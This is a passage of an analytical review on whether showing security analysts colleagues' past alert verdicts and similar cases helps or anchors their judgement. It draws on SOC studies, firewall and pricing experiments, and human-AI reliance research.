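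Each analyst had 30 minutes to review six cases from their own SOC. The cases were weeks old and covered 24 alerts and more than 30,000 logged events. Analysts had their usual tools but couldn't consult each other or use AI. For each case they decided whether the alarm was true or false, and explained why in their own words. The researchers had checked the correct answers against the SOC's incident records and its database of machines. Three reviewers then judged the explanations.

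The analysts got 60 of 72 verdicts right (83%), but they gave a correct explanation for only 22 of those 60 (the paper's results for the individual cases add up to 23). Another 35 had a wrong or vague explanation, and 3 had none. Some analysts only repeated the name of the alert or pasted the software's output. Greater experience and confidence weren't reliably associated with better explanations.

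The easiest case was a scheduled scan for security weaknesses. All 12 analysts recognised it as harmless, and 8 could explain why, because the database of machines identified the scanner. In another case, a firewall rule allowed unusual traffic from software developers' machines. Eleven analysts correctly called this a false alarm, but only one explained it properly.

When that case becomes a past alert, later analysts need the missing explanation to tell whether the verdict applies to their own alert. They couldn't tell from "looks normal" that the verdict doesn't cover the same traffic from the accounts department, but they could from "developer traffic, allowed by a firewall rule for the developers' network".

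Some of the verdicts would also have made bad precedents. Two of the six cases were real attacks that security tools had already blocked. Going by the paper's results for each analyst, analysts gave 45 "false alarm" verdicts, and 4 of these (9%) were about the real attacks. The researchers chose the mix of cases, so this percentage isn't an estimate of how often benign records are wrong in general.

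The researchers' own answers contain a contradiction, even though they picked out and checked only a small set of cases. The paper classifies a case about Windows connectivity checks as an obvious false alarm, but a footnote describes it as a true alarm because the machine should never have produced that traffic. If the footnote is right, nine analysts whom the paper counts as correct were wrong, and three whom it counts as wrong were right. The total number of correct verdicts would then fall from 60 to 54, and 13 of the 45 "false alarm" verdicts would be wrong.

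Moosmann and colleagues think the analysts relied more on intuition than on explicit reasoning, but acknowledge that some may have known the reason and expressed it badly. Most of the analysts said they needed more time, but analysts working through a real queue are also short of time and may not write better explanations. The study, with 12 people at one SOC, is too small to show how common the problem is.

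### Keeping the old diagnosis separate

*Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) deals with a similar problem at Meta, where an AI system of the same name uses reports of past incidents to look for the causes of infrastructure outages. Those reports mix what engineers could see at the time with what they worked out afterwards. Ghosh and colleagues warn that giving the system a whole report can reveal the answer, add irrelevant details and bias it toward the past incident's cause.

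Diviner first turns each reviewed report into a short "failure signature" that lists the context, symptoms, cause and fix, along with the evidence that distinguished the real cause from other possible ones. It indexes the context, symptoms, cause and fix separately, so a search on symptoms can find incidents that looked the same at the start but had different causes. If it indexed each report as one long text, matches could depend mostly on the account of how the engineers solved the problem.

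For Jane's login, the symptom would be an unfamiliar sign-in at night from a new country. A search for this symptom might return one past login where the user was on holiday and another where a thief had the password. The distinguishing evidence could be a phone call to the user in the first case and a new mail-forwarding rule in the second. The analyst would then have two possible explanations and a way to tell them apart. Ghosh and colleagues write that outages share "the prior investigation path and its tests, not its conclusion". In Diviner, a past incident can only suggest what to check, and findings must rest on current evidence.

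This seems a sensible way to store past alerts too, but there is little direct evidence for it. Diviner named the exact cause in 45% of the cases that Ghosh and colleagues scored and pointed in a useful direction in 60%. The whole system was better at naming causes than a plain AI agent, but they didn't test the signatures separately. Diviner also deals with outages rather than security alerts, and an AI reads its signatures. A security analyst might skip to the old verdict if it is on the same screen.

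### When a wrong verdict becomes the next precedent

Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that analysts without a history display miss 10% of attacks of a certain type. With the display, they see how a colleague recorded the previous attack of that type. They then miss 5% if the colleague correctly recorded it as malicious, but 40% if the colleague wrongly recorded it as benign. The next analyst to handle such an attack then sees their verdict.

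Let m be the share of attacks that analysts miss in the long run. A share m of the precedents is then wrong, so

m = 0.05 × (1 − m) + 0.40 × m

This gives m = 0.05 ÷ 0.65, or about 7.7%. Analysts missed 10% of attacks before the display was introduced, so it helps on average. If they miss 60% of attacks after a wrong precedent instead of 40%, m rises to 0.05 ÷ 0.45, or about 11.1%, and the display does harm. If they miss 55%, m is 10% and the display makes no difference on average.

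The display makes misses cluster, even when it lowers the average miss rate. Without the display, the chance of missing three particular attacks in a row is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. With it, the chance is 0.077 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 1 in 81. An intruder who gets in once with a stolen password may well try the same method again, and the second attempt is four times as likely to succeed with the display as without it.

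Correcting the records reduces these runs of misses more than it reduces the overall miss rate. If a reviewer corrects half of the wrong verdicts before the next attack, the long-run miss rate falls only from 7.7% to 6.1%, but the chance of three misses in a row falls by three quarters, to about 1 in 326.

The example is simpler than a real display, which would show several past alerts, most of them about harmless activity. An analyst could overlook one correctly recorded attack in a long list of benign verdicts, or the attack could stand out. The SOC may not notice the runs either, because its statistics count each missed attack as a harmless alert.

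### What to check before showing an outcome

The record should show whether the verdict came from an analyst, a rule that closes alerts automatically, or nobody, as with the default label at Sophos. Ideally, a second person would also review the verdict. For *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test of AI systems that investigate security incidents, one engineer labelled each case and another reviewed it. They disagreed on about 8% of cases, even though they had three to eight years of experience and the activity was simulated. A SOC doesn't have enough staff to review every alert twice, but it could start with the records that the display shows most often, since a mistake in those misleads the most analysts.

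How the analyst reached the verdict matters as much. A note saying "Called Jane, she is in Lisbon" is positive evidence of a harmless cause. "Found nothing suspicious" is weaker, and isn't evidence at all if the search failed. Diviner records whether a search found nothing or timed out, and only a valid empty result can count as evidence. Liu and Wang's triage software rejects any verdict that doesn't cite a current observation supporting it. A SOC could ask its analysts to cite one too when they close an alert, though busy analysts may paste in the alert text, as some did in Moosmann and colleagues' study.

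Even careful analysts can't easily verify some alerts. *When Benign Is Unverified* (2026), a paper on detecting malware in computer memory, describes benign examples that analysts can't distinguish from malicious ones using their usual indicators. One cause is that legitimate security software also triggers detection rules. Because the benign label may still be correct, the paper recommends keeping it and noting the difficulty beside the example. A history display could include the same note.

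An alert's date shows how old its verdict is, but the display should also show when somebody last confirmed that verdict. Eckhoff and colleagues recommend removing obsolete attacks from the stored cases, or at least ranking them lower. A good time to do this is when the firewall or the detection rules change.

Finally, the software should log whether the analyst saw earlier verdicts before deciding, so that the record shows whether the verdict was independent.

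Hiding every outcome that fails these checks also distorts the picture. Suppose that of Jane's 20 past alerts, analysts properly verified only the malicious one and 4 of the benign ones. Dropping the other 15 would raise the starting estimate from 9% to 29%. That is probably too high, because analysts are more likely to verify an alert that already looks suspicious. A better display would show all 20 and replace "19 of 20 benign" with "1 malicious, 4 benign and confirmed with the user, 15 closed without confirmation".

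## What past decisions do to security staff's trust and choices

Even a carefully checked record is only worth showing if it helps analysts make better decisions. The most direct evidence comes from a small experiment in *Social Transparency in Network Monitoring and Security Systems* (Soroko, Savino and colleagues, 2023). Twelve system administrators saw a recommendation from an AI firewall, with and without comments from colleagues who had dealt with similar recommendations. More of them followed the recommendation when they saw the comments, but the experiment couldn't show whether they were right to.

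### One firewall recommendation, seen twice

System administrators run an organisation's computers and networks, and security is often only part of the job. The 12 administrators in the study had an average of 11.6 years' experience, but 10 had never worked with an AI-based system. In a 45-minute video call, each looked at slides of an imaginary firewall that had detected a new connection between the company's web server and an unknown device. The firewall recommended continuing to allow the connection and listed the information it had used.

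One version of the slide also showed comments from three fictional colleagues about what they had done when the firewall made the same recommendation in a similar situation. Each comment gave the colleague's identity, the decision, the date and the reason. Every administrator saw both versions and answered the same questions after each.

| Answer | Without comments | With comments |
|---|---|---|
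| Would follow the recommendation | 3 | 7 |
| Would override it | 9 | 5 |
| Trusted the firewall's output | 6 | 7 |
| Did not trust it | 3 | 5 |
| Not sure | 3 | 0 |
| Median confidence in own decision (out of 5) | 3.5 | 4 |

Without the comments, six administrators trusted the output but only three would have followed it, so at least three would have overridden advice they trusted. Most of the 12 said that when in doubt they would rather block a connection than risk an intrusion. With the comments, four more people followed the advice, but only one more trusted it and two more distrusted it. The comments seem to have done more to help people decide, in either direction, than to raise their trust.

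Soroko and colleagues don't report a significance test for the change from three to seven. At best, four people switched to following the advice and nobody switched away from it. If the comments had no effect and switches in both directions were equally likely, all four would go the same way one time in eight, so the change could easily be due to chance. The rise in confidence was statistically significant (p = 0.018), but people can become more confident without becoming more accurate.

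The administrators also answered 11 questions about how far they trusted the decision-making process, covering reliability, technical competence, personal attachment and overall trustworthiness. With the comments, people found the process more trustworthy, were more confident that it worked well, liked it more and were less wary of it. These four changes were significant, and each median moved by one point. The other seven answers showed no significant change, so the comments improved people's general impression without raising all their ratings. In both versions, the administrators still wanted changes to make the process more thorough.

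Even the four changes are weak evidence. Their p-values range from 0.015 to 0.048, and a standard correction for asking 11 questions would require a value below about 0.005. The questions are also ambiguous as measures of trust in the firewall. In the version with comments, the "decision-making process" includes the colleagues, so an administrator could rate it more highly without trusting the firewall more.

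In the interviews, most of the administrators liked the idea of seeing past decisions. They pointed out that in a large company it is hard to know who has dealt with a problem before, and harder to ask once that person has left. One said the comments made him stop and think, and that he would have allowed the connection without them. If his questionnaire answers matched what he said, at least five others must have switched the other way.

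Other administrators feared that the comments would stop people from thinking. One said that when you see colleagues have allowed the traffic, you assume it can't be that bad, and pressing "allow" is much faster than looking closely. Some thought people would be especially likely to copy a colleague they knew well, including that colleague's mistakes. These are predictions about how other people would behave, and nobody in the experiment had the chance to check a colleague's decision or skip the check.

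The administrators complained that they couldn't tell what made the earlier situations "similar", and wanted to see decisions about the same device or internet address. They also cared about who had written the comments, and generally valued technical details more than colleagues' opinions. Soroko and colleagues based design recommendations on these complaints.

The biggest limitation is that the scenario has no right answer. The comments raised the number of correct decisions from three to seven if the unknown device was harmless, but cut it from nine to five if the device belonged to an intruder. The administrators also worked from static slides instead of a working system, with no logs to search and no queue of other alerts, so they may have given the comments more weight than they would at work.

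The comments also combined a colleague's decision with the reason for it. In the earlier comment on Jane Doe's login, the useful part is that she is in Lisbon, which an analyst could learn just as well from a travel calendar. Soroko et al. suggest that confidence rose either because people had more information or because they felt reassured that colleagues had made the same choice and would share the responsibility. Separating these explanations would require a third version with the same facts but no mention of colleagues.

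### Following colleagues instead of the AI

Soroko and colleagues were testing social transparency, which means showing the users of an AI system how other people have responded to its recommendations. *Expanding Explainability* (Ehsan, Liao and colleagues, 2021) proposed it as a supplement to technical explanations of an AI's output. In workshops for that paper, 21 people from eight technology companies settled on four things they wanted to know about past decisions: who did what, when and why. Soroko and colleagues used the same four in their comments.

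Ehsan and colleagues then interviewed 29 people, of whom 11 worked in cybersecurity and five were SOC analysts. Each played a salesperson whose AI tool recommended a price of $100 for a piece of software. They named a price, saw what three colleagues had done with earlier recommendations, and named a price again. One colleague was a director who had sold below cost to keep a customer.

After seeing the past decisions, 26 of the 29 lowered their price, and the average fell from $110.70 to $73.80. Average confidence rose from 6.4 to 8.3 out of 10. Participants moved from slightly above the AI's price to well below it, whereas in Soroko et al.'s experiment more people did what the AI recommended. Both results make sense if people were mainly following their colleagues. A history display could therefore make analysts rely more or less on a detector, depending on what colleagues did with its earlier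 alerts.

The prices also bunched together, with their standard deviation falling from $57.20 to $15.80. Perhaps everyone learned something true about what the customer would pay, or perhaps they all copied the director. The exercise had no correct price, so we can't tell from the figures which happened.

Some interviewees valued past decisions for reasons that had little to do with whether those decisions were right. One SOC analyst said that if a colleague had already made the same choice, "it distributes the risk". This is a sensible way for analysts to protect themselves from blame, but it works just as well when the colleague was wrong. Others wanted precedents for rejecting the AI's advice because their employers required them to use the system and they felt unable to reject its advice on their own. Such precedents could reduce over-reliance on the AI but increase over-reliance on past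 decisions. Another analyst reported less confidence in the AI but more self-confidence.

### Tools that use the past during alert work

Three more recent studies used actual alerts or realistic test data, but none showed colleagues' verdicts on screen. *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert* (Kersten, Beelen and colleagues, 2025) describes two studies at a commercial SOC. In the first, five interns working as tier 1 analysts thought aloud during 400 investigations. They recalled related alerts from memory in 22% of the investigations, but only once looked up how often an alert had fired before.

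The researchers then built a support tool with a checklist of what to examine, space for notes and a one-click search for an alert's history. About a year later, four other interns used it for 36 investigations of alerts taken from the first study. When the alert came from an attack, they looked at related alerts every time, compared with half the time in the first study. For harmless alerts, they did so 75% of the time, up from 48%. Most of this increase came from checking how often the alert had fired.

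Investigations of attacks took a median of 5.5 actions, down from 8 in the first study. Investigations of harmless alerts took no fewer actions, and some interns kept searching after they had enough evidence to close the alert. Kersten and colleagues compared the information analysts gathered and the steps they took, so their comparison does not show whether more of the verdicts were right.

The one-click search showed how many times an alert had fired but not how those alerts turned out. One intern found that an alert had fired 142 times and remarked that this was a lot. That alert came from an attack the researchers had planted. An analyst who took frequent firing as a sign of a false alarm would have wrongly closed it.

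The study can't isolate the effect of the history either. It compared different groups of people a year apart, and the tool provided a checklist as well as the history. If the tool did improve verdicts, the checklist could be the reason. In an earlier study, members of the same team found that following the procedure behind the checklist raised the odds of a correct verdict by 167%.

*ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) describes software that learns which types of evidence earlier investigators requested, such as packet counts or timing, and suggests what an analyst should look at for a new alert. The earlier investigators were software agents, because the researchers had no suitable records from real analysts.

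Thirteen people tested ContextBuddy, 12 of whom had never used an intrusion detection system. Each person classified four alerts with all the evidence on the screen and four with only the evidence ContextBuddy had selected. With the selected evidence, accuracy rose from 65.4% (34 of 52 answers) to 86.5% (45 of 52), and the average time per alert fell from 187 to 142 seconds. Seven of the 11 extra correct answers came from a difficult type of false alarm that nobody had classified correctly with all the evidence.

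When people could bring back the evidence that ContextBuddy had left out, accuracy fell back to 65.4%. Tiredness may be part of the reason, since everyone did this round last. Still, people did best when they had less to look at, whereas Soroko and colleagues' comments gave analysts more. The ContextBuddy participants also never saw an earlier verdict, so they could not copy one.

Trust didn't rise with accuracy. Participants' average trust rating for the AI's explanations was 4.95 in the most accurate round and 5.23 with all the evidence, a small difference that may well be chance. Singh and colleagues gave participants historical averages to compare with each alert whether or not ContextBuddy had selected the evidence, so the experiment tested the selection of evidence and not the value of seeing history.

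The AI companion that Banstola and colleagues deployed at a university SOC in 2026 gathers evidence about an alert and drafts a report for the analyst, but it has no tool for looking up past verdicts. Six analysts used it on 108 tickets (the SOC's records of alerts) over about three months. They agreed with its verdict on only 67% of the tickets and kept its recommended action on 69%, so the high rate of text reuse mentioned earlier greatly overstates how much they relied on its judgement.

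The companion was uncertain about 40 alerts, and analysts closed 26 of these as benign. Fifteen of the 26 were caused by connections through a tunnelling service, which look suspicious in isolation but are ordinary on a network full of students' own devices. The analysts knew from experience how common these connections were, but the companion lacked this information. A history display could presumably have provided it to the companion or to a new analyst. However, nobody independently checked the analysts' verdicts, and an intruder using the same service would have looked ordinary too.

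Adding screenshots of the companion's sources had a more visible effect on how often analysts used it. In its first four weeks, they used it on only three tickets. Banstola and colleagues then added the screenshots, which showed the outside services and internal tools it had consulted, so that analysts could check its statements without repeating the searches. By the last four weeks, analysts were using it on 47.9% of the SOC's tickets. Other features and the analysts' shifts also changed during this time, so the screenshots may not explain the whole increase. A history display that links each past alert to its original logs could have a similar effect, but a test would need to separate the effect of the links from that of the verdicts.

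Larger experiments with security staff are possible. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) describes a trial in which 167 security analysts each sorted 25 emails. One group of 56 saw an AI's verdict, a short reason and a note about its accuracy. The researchers included emails that the AI had judged wrongly, so they could compare how analysts with and without its help handled those emails. The group wasn't shown past cases, but the same design would work for testing their effects.

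### Learning from experience instead of a display

Analysts also learn about a detector by working through its alerts. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) tested the effect of this experience on 52 people recruited through a university's computing courses and its IT security office, 51 of whom were included in the analysis. Each person judged 50 alerts about accounts that had logged in from two cities too far apart for the time between the logins. Half the alerts were false alarms for one group, compared with 86% for the other. Nobody told participants the rate or whether their answers were right.

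The median participant escalated 83% of the real attacks in the first group and 86% in the second, which isn't a significant difference. The second group took about 40% longer. Precision, the share of escalated alerts that were real attacks, fell from a median of 80% to 33%. Most of this drop follows from how precision is calculated, though the paper treats it as worse performance by the analysts.

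Suppose an analyst escalates 83% of attacks and 21% of false alarms. In the first group, which had 25 of each, that analyst would make about 21 correct escalations and 5 needless ones, for a precision of 80%. In the second, which had 7 attacks and 43 false alarms, the same analyst would make about 6 correct escalations and 9 needless ones, and precision would fall to 39% even though the analyst's judgement hadn't changed. The median share of correct decisions was also nearly the same in the two groups, at 74% and 76%. The high false-alarm rate did slow people down in the experiment, perhaps because they checked more carefully or had seen too few attacks to recognise one quickly.

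A 2012 experiment by Dutt and colleagues, cited in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, gives clearer evidence that experience affects judgement. In training, 52% of one group's alerts were real threats, compared with 12% of the other's. Both groups then judged alerts of which 32% were real threats. The first group caught more threats and raised fewer false alarms. Seeing more attacks seems to have taught people to recognise them, because if the training had only made them expect more attacks, they should have raised more false alarms.

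Showing analysts how often past alerts were real attacks can't help them learn to tell attacks from false alarms. In several experiments outside security, people who learned that an alarm system was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time followed its alarms about that often. This can lead to more mistakes than always following the alarm. If an alarm is right 75% of the time, both kinds of error are equally bad and there is nothing else to go on, always following it gives 75% correct decisions, while following a random 75% of alarms gives 62.5% (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). A history display that includes a few past attacks with their evidence might help analysts tell attacks from false alarms, while a count could only change how often they escalate.

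The order in which people see an AI succeed or make mistakes may also affect how much they trust it. Malamas and Koutras (2026), in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, had people triage simulated alerts with an AI's help. They report that participants who saw the AI get early alerts right came to accept its advice almost automatically, while those who saw it make an early mistake kept checking and overriding it, even after it improved. This would be a kind of anchoring on the AI's first few results.

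This study's weight is hard to judge because the paper gives neither the number of participants nor any statistical tests. It also states that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order, which doesn't fit with a comparison between people who saw an early mistake and people who didn't. The pattern is plausible, but Malamas and Koutras haven't established it.

### Trust, reliance and accuracy

There is only weak evidence that past decisions raise trust in an automated recommendation. In Soroko and colleagues' study, administrators formed a better general impression of the process, but the number who trusted the firewall barely changed. Some of Ehsan and colleagues' interviewees trusted the AI less. Participants in both studies became more confident in their own decisions, so a SOC that uses confidence to measure trust in its detector could mistake the effect of colleagues' past decisions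 for greater trust in the detector.

Past decisions probably affect reliance. Nearly everyone in the pricing exercise changed their answer after seeing them, and the firewall experiment, despite its size, also suggests an effect. Both studies asked people what they would do in an imaginary case, so neither gives a usable estimate of how often an analyst with logs to search and a queue to clear would follow a past verdict. The direction of the effect may also vary between alerts, since seeing many benign verdicts encourages analysts to close an alert, while seeing a recent attack encourages them to escalate it.

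None of these studies measured whether security staff reach more correct verdicts after seeing colleagues' past verdicts. ContextBuddy's gain came from novices who saw selected evidence and no verdicts, and the SOC studies didn't compare analysts' accuracy with and without a history display. This gap matters more because confidence rises, and a more confident analyst has less reason to investigate. Experiments outside security that showed people similar cases have measured accuracy, because the researchers knew the right answers.

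## Whether similar cases expose the detector's mistakes or hide them

Researchers use the term "example-based explanation" for similar past cases shown beside an AI's recommendation. In a 2023 experiment, these cases helped people catch the AI's mistakes, but in a 2024 experiment they made people more likely to accept those mistakes. The participants were not security staff, and they estimated incomes, guessed professions or identified birds, so the reasons behind the results matter more for alerts than the exact figures.

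### Two similar cases with the right answers

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) recruited 26 people, most of them experienced with machine learning. Half read census profiles and judged whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. The rest read online biographies and picked each person's profession from five options. Everyone judged 16 cases alone, then the same 16 with an AI's prediction, thinking aloud throughout. For eight cases, the screen also showed how much each feature, such as age or a particular word, had contributed to the prediction. For the other eight, it showed the two most similar cases from the AI's training data, each with the AI's prediction and the true answer.

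Participants got 71.1% of the incomes right with similar cases, 60.6% with feature explanations and 61.1% alone. For biographies, the figures were 71.2%, 64.4% and 60.0%. The AI was right in 62.5% of the cases, so people with similar cases did better than people or the AI alone. They also did more than copy the most similar case's true answer, which would have scored only 63% on incomes and 60% on biographies.

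In the paper's detailed counts, similar cases helped participants more than feature explanations did only when the AI was wrong. In those cases, participants gave 34 correct answers out of 78 with similar cases and 16 out of 78 with feature explanations. When the AI was right, they gave 114 correct answers out of 130 with either kind of explanation.

Suppose the AI predicts that a 45-year-old manager earns more than $50,000. The screen also shows two similar managers for whom the AI made the same prediction, but both earned less. Most participants who saw two such errors and already doubted the new prediction were eager to discredit it. They were right to be, because whenever the AI was wrong about both similar cases, it was also wrong about the new one.

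But this warning appeared in fewer than a third of the cases where the AI was wrong. Adding up the counts for both tasks gives this picture of the AI's 78 wrong predictions:

| AI's record on the two similar cases | Decisions | Correct alone | Correct with AI and similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong on both | 23 | 15 (65%) | 20 (87%) |
| Wrong on one | 22 | 10 (45%) | 5 (23%) |
| Right on both | 33 | 13 (39%) | 9 (27%) |

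People caught more of the AI's mistakes when it had visibly failed twice, and fewer when it had failed once or not at all. A clean record on similar cases may have made the new mistake more convincing. The AI's prediction itself could also explain some of the drop, because no group saw the prediction without an explanation.

Chen and colleagues call their statistical analysis exploratory and ask readers to focus on the trends. They had few participants, wanted mainly to learn how people reason, and based these categories on what participants said they had noticed. The improvement from similar cases over working alone was significant for biographies (p = 0.04) but borderline for incomes (p = 0.07).

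The AI also made more mistakes in the experiment than it normally would, because the researchers deliberately gave each person six wrong predictions among 16 cases to study over-reliance. On new data, the income model was right 80.8% of the time and the biography model 75.4%. At that accuracy, people shown similar cases would have scored about 81% on incomes and 76% on biographies if they had handled right and wrong predictions as well as they did in the experiment. Their advantage over the AI alone would have practically disappeared, though they would still have beaten people shown feature explanations, who would have scored about 73% on both tasks.

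Participants' preferences were a poor guide to what helped them. Ten preferred similar cases and eleven preferred feature explanations, but seven of those eleven did better with similar cases. A SOC that chooses a history display by asking analysts which they prefer could easily choose the less helpful one.

### Similar photographs without answers

Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, ran a larger experiment with 274 people recruited online and at a university. Participants identified the birds in 12 photographs, using a reference picture of each species. After each answer, they saw an AI's suggestion and could change their answer. The AI was right about 7 of the 12 birds.

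The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. The first saw only the suggestion, and the second also saw which parts of the photograph had influenced the AI. The third saw two similar photographs from the training data, and the fourth saw similar photographs with the influential parts highlighted.

| Explanation | Kept a right answer when the AI was wrong | Switched to the AI's answer when only the AI was right | Final accuracy |
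|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.8% | 41.1% | 66.9% |
| Features | 83.7% | 33.1% | 65.5% |
| Similar photographs | 79.3% | 49.0% | 65.4% |
| Both | 72.7% | 50.4% | 63.4% |

When the AI disagreed with a right answer, people who saw similar photographs kept that answer less often than people given no explanation. With the two similar-photograph groups combined, the difference was between 1.0 and 24.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval). The size of the effect is very uncertain because this interval is wide and Casolin and colleagues chose their comparisons after collecting the data.

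Final accuracy barely differed between the groups, partly because people shown similar photographs also accepted more of the AI's right suggestions. Accepting a wrong suggestion and rejecting a right one are equally bad in a bird quiz. But in a SOC, a display that leads analysts to accept more recommendations, both good and bad, could do a lot of harm if the bad ones are recommendations to close real attacks.

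In a second test, participants had to guess what the AI would suggest for four new photographs, using only the explanations. When the AI was wrong and both similar photographs showed the species it had suggested, people shown similar photographs guessed its suggestion 33.6 percentage points more often than people shown feature explanations. This may not show better understanding, because two photographs of the suggested species largely reveal the AI's answer. Casolin and colleagues also doubt that the test measured understanding, since people could tell what the AI would suggest without knowing why.

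Unlike Chen and colleagues, they didn't label the similar photographs with the true species or the AI's predictions. They left the labels out so that every kind of explanation contained roughly the same information. As a result, participants couldn't see when the AI had misidentified a similar bird.

### Three photographs of the wrong bird

Similar cases can also make wrong advice look well supported. Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues tested this in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) with 136 people. Beside an AI's identification of a bird, 67 of them saw three similar photographs and the others saw a written explanation. The researchers chose images so that the AI was wrong half the time and the photographs agreed with its answer in half the cases. They found similar photographs using the same kind of image comparison as Tschandl and colleagues' 2020 study of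 skin-cancer diagnosis, where similar images were one of four kinds of help for clinicians.

The researchers used a short quiz to separate experts from non-experts. When the AI was wrong, experts who had started with the right answer kept it 57% of the time if at least two of the three photographs showed a different species from the one the AI named, and 29% of the time if all three showed the species it named. Some of the photographs that didn't match the AI's answer showed the true species, so they may have helped experts recognise the bird as well as doubt the AI. Written explanations had no significant effect of this kind.

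Non-experts kept a right answer only 4% of the time when the photographs agreed with the AI and 6% when they disagreed. The photographs were unlabelled, so people who couldn't tell the species apart would often have missed the disagreement.

Non-experts who had started with a wrong answer also accepted the AI's correct one less often when the photographs disagreed with it (65% of the time) than when they agreed (91%). A search tool that returns poor matches could therefore make analysts reject good recommendations.

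Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Imperfections of XAI*, reported the same 57% and 29%, but they reanalysed the original 136 participants, so this isn't a replication. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes a follow-up experiment in which people identified architectural styles with written explanations. Wrong explanations made them worse at the task both with the AI's help and later without it. If misleading past alerts have a similar effect, a junior analyst could apply the wrong lesson to alerts with no history.

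Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, compared four kinds of explanation on two tasks, predicting whether a defendant would reoffend and identifying the type of forest in an area. Casolin and colleagues summarise the results as showing that feature explanations helped people accept the AI's correct predictions and reject its wrong ones, but similar cases didn't. Chen and colleagues suggest this was because Wang and Yin only used examples that the AI had predicted correctly, so the examples couldn't show people that the AI makes mistakes on cases like the new one.

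### Why the results differ

These results best fit the explanation that similar cases help when they let people see the AI's past mistakes. Only Chen and colleagues showed people where the AI had gone wrong, and their participants resisted its wrong predictions far better with similar cases than with feature explanations. The difference between the rows of their table is also hard to explain if similar cases always help or always mislead. However, Casolin and colleagues cite another image experiment, by Humer and colleagues, in which examples helped people identify wrong AI advice, and the pattern rests on a handful of quite different studies.

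Chen and colleagues' experiment also can't show whether people needed to see the AI's earlier predictions. If two similar managers both earned less than $50,000, their true incomes are already evidence against a prediction that a third earns more. One participant said they trusted the true answers more than the AI's predictions. None of these experiments compared showing people the true answers alone with showing them the AI's earlier predictions as well, the comparison a SOC would most need.

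Thinking aloud may have made Chen and colleagues' participants look more carefully. That can't fully explain the result, because they also thought aloud with feature explanations and still followed most of the AI's wrong predictions. But similar cases may only help people who take the time to compare them, and an analyst with 200 alerts waiting may not.

Better examples might not solve the problem either, depending on how "better" is measured. Both bird experiments counted similar photographs as good or correct if they matched the AI's answer, even when that answer was wrong. A search tool built to score well on this measure would find more convincing support for bad recommendations. Microsoft's Copilot Guided Response runs this risk when it puts past incidents with the grade it suggests at the top of the list. It is safer to measure whether similar cases help predict the true outcome, as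 Weerts and colleagues did in their simulation of fraud review.

The effect of similar cases depends on people's skill. In Casolin and colleagues' experiment, similar photographs affected reliance mainly among people who were at least as accurate as the AI. In Morrison and colleagues' study, it was also the experts whom matching photographs misled. This is partly because only people who start with a right answer can switch to a wrong one.

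Chen and colleagues argue that visible mistakes should especially help people who know little about the task, since noticing that the AI was wrong twice takes no expertise. Their five weakest participants did improve, from 43.8% alone to 52.5% with similar cases. But the researchers picked these five by their low scores, and people who score unusually low on one test tend to do better on the next anyway.

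Newer work hasn't settled the question. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, gave adapted versions of Chen and colleagues' two tasks to 14 language models instead of people. On the income task, each model's ranking of the three conditions (no AI, features and similar cases) correlated positively with the human ranking, but only four models matched it exactly. Half of all possible rankings would correlate positively with the human one, so a positive correlation for one model means little. On the biography task, the models did so well without help that explanations had little room to improve their accuracy. The experiment also can't show whether busy people would notice the AI's past mistakes.

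Mixed results are common in this field. Among the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, seven found that explanations or other aids helped people rely on AI appropriately, five found that the aids made reliance worse, and six found no clear effect.

### "Closed as benign" and "the software was wrong"

A past alert marked "closed as benign" shows the analyst how a colleague dealt with a similar login. The label "Detector said malicious, investigation found benign" also shows that the detector was wrong and that somebody checked. The difference matters most when software recommends how to handle the new alert, because the same benign outcome can count for or against the recommendation.

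Suppose, with invented numbers, that triage software has assessed 20 logins like Jane Doe's and analysts have properly investigated them all. The software recommended escalating ten, two of which were attacks, and closing the other ten, none of which were attacks. A display of outcomes alone would show "18 of 20 benign" whether the software recommends escalating or closing Jane's login. With the same uniform prior as before, that implies a 14% chance of an attack.

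If the display includes the earlier recommendations, the analyst can look only at the logins that received the same recommendation as Jane's. The chance of an attack is then 25% (3/12) if the software recommends escalating her login and 8% (1/12) if it recommends closing it. The analyst can also see that eight of the ten earlier recommendations to escalate were false alarms.

Those false alarms are a much weaker warning than the mistakes in Chen and colleagues' experiment. There, the AI was right more often than not, and whenever it was wrong on two similar cases, it was also wrong on the new one. Many detectors are wrong most of the time, so two false alarms beside a new alert are common. If 95% of a detector's alerts are false, and the past alerts' outcomes are unrelated to the new one's, then about 90% of real attacks will also appear beside two false alarms (0.95 × 0.95). An analyst who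 took two false alarms as a sign that the detector was wrong again would dismiss those attacks.

"Software said benign, investigation found an attack" would be a more useful warning. It should be rarer, and it bears directly on whether to accept a recommendation to close Jane's alert. But a SOC is also less likely to discover this kind of mistake. If an analyst follows a wrong recommendation to close an alert, the record shows only that the analyst and the software agreed. Chen and colleagues could show every mistake because they knew every true answer. A history display also can't show attacks that never triggered an alert.

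Each past alert should appear with the recommendation the software gave at the time. A SOC could fill gaps in the record by running its current model on old alerts, but if the vendor trained the model on those alerts, it would probably get more of them right than it does with new ones. Analysts would then see mistakes less often than the software makes them on new alerts.

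## Telling anchoring from reasonable use of experience

An analyst can anchor on a record of past alerts even when the record is accurate. The closest evidence from professionals comes from medicine, where doctors see patients who resemble an earlier patient but have a different disease.

### Why people stay close to the first number

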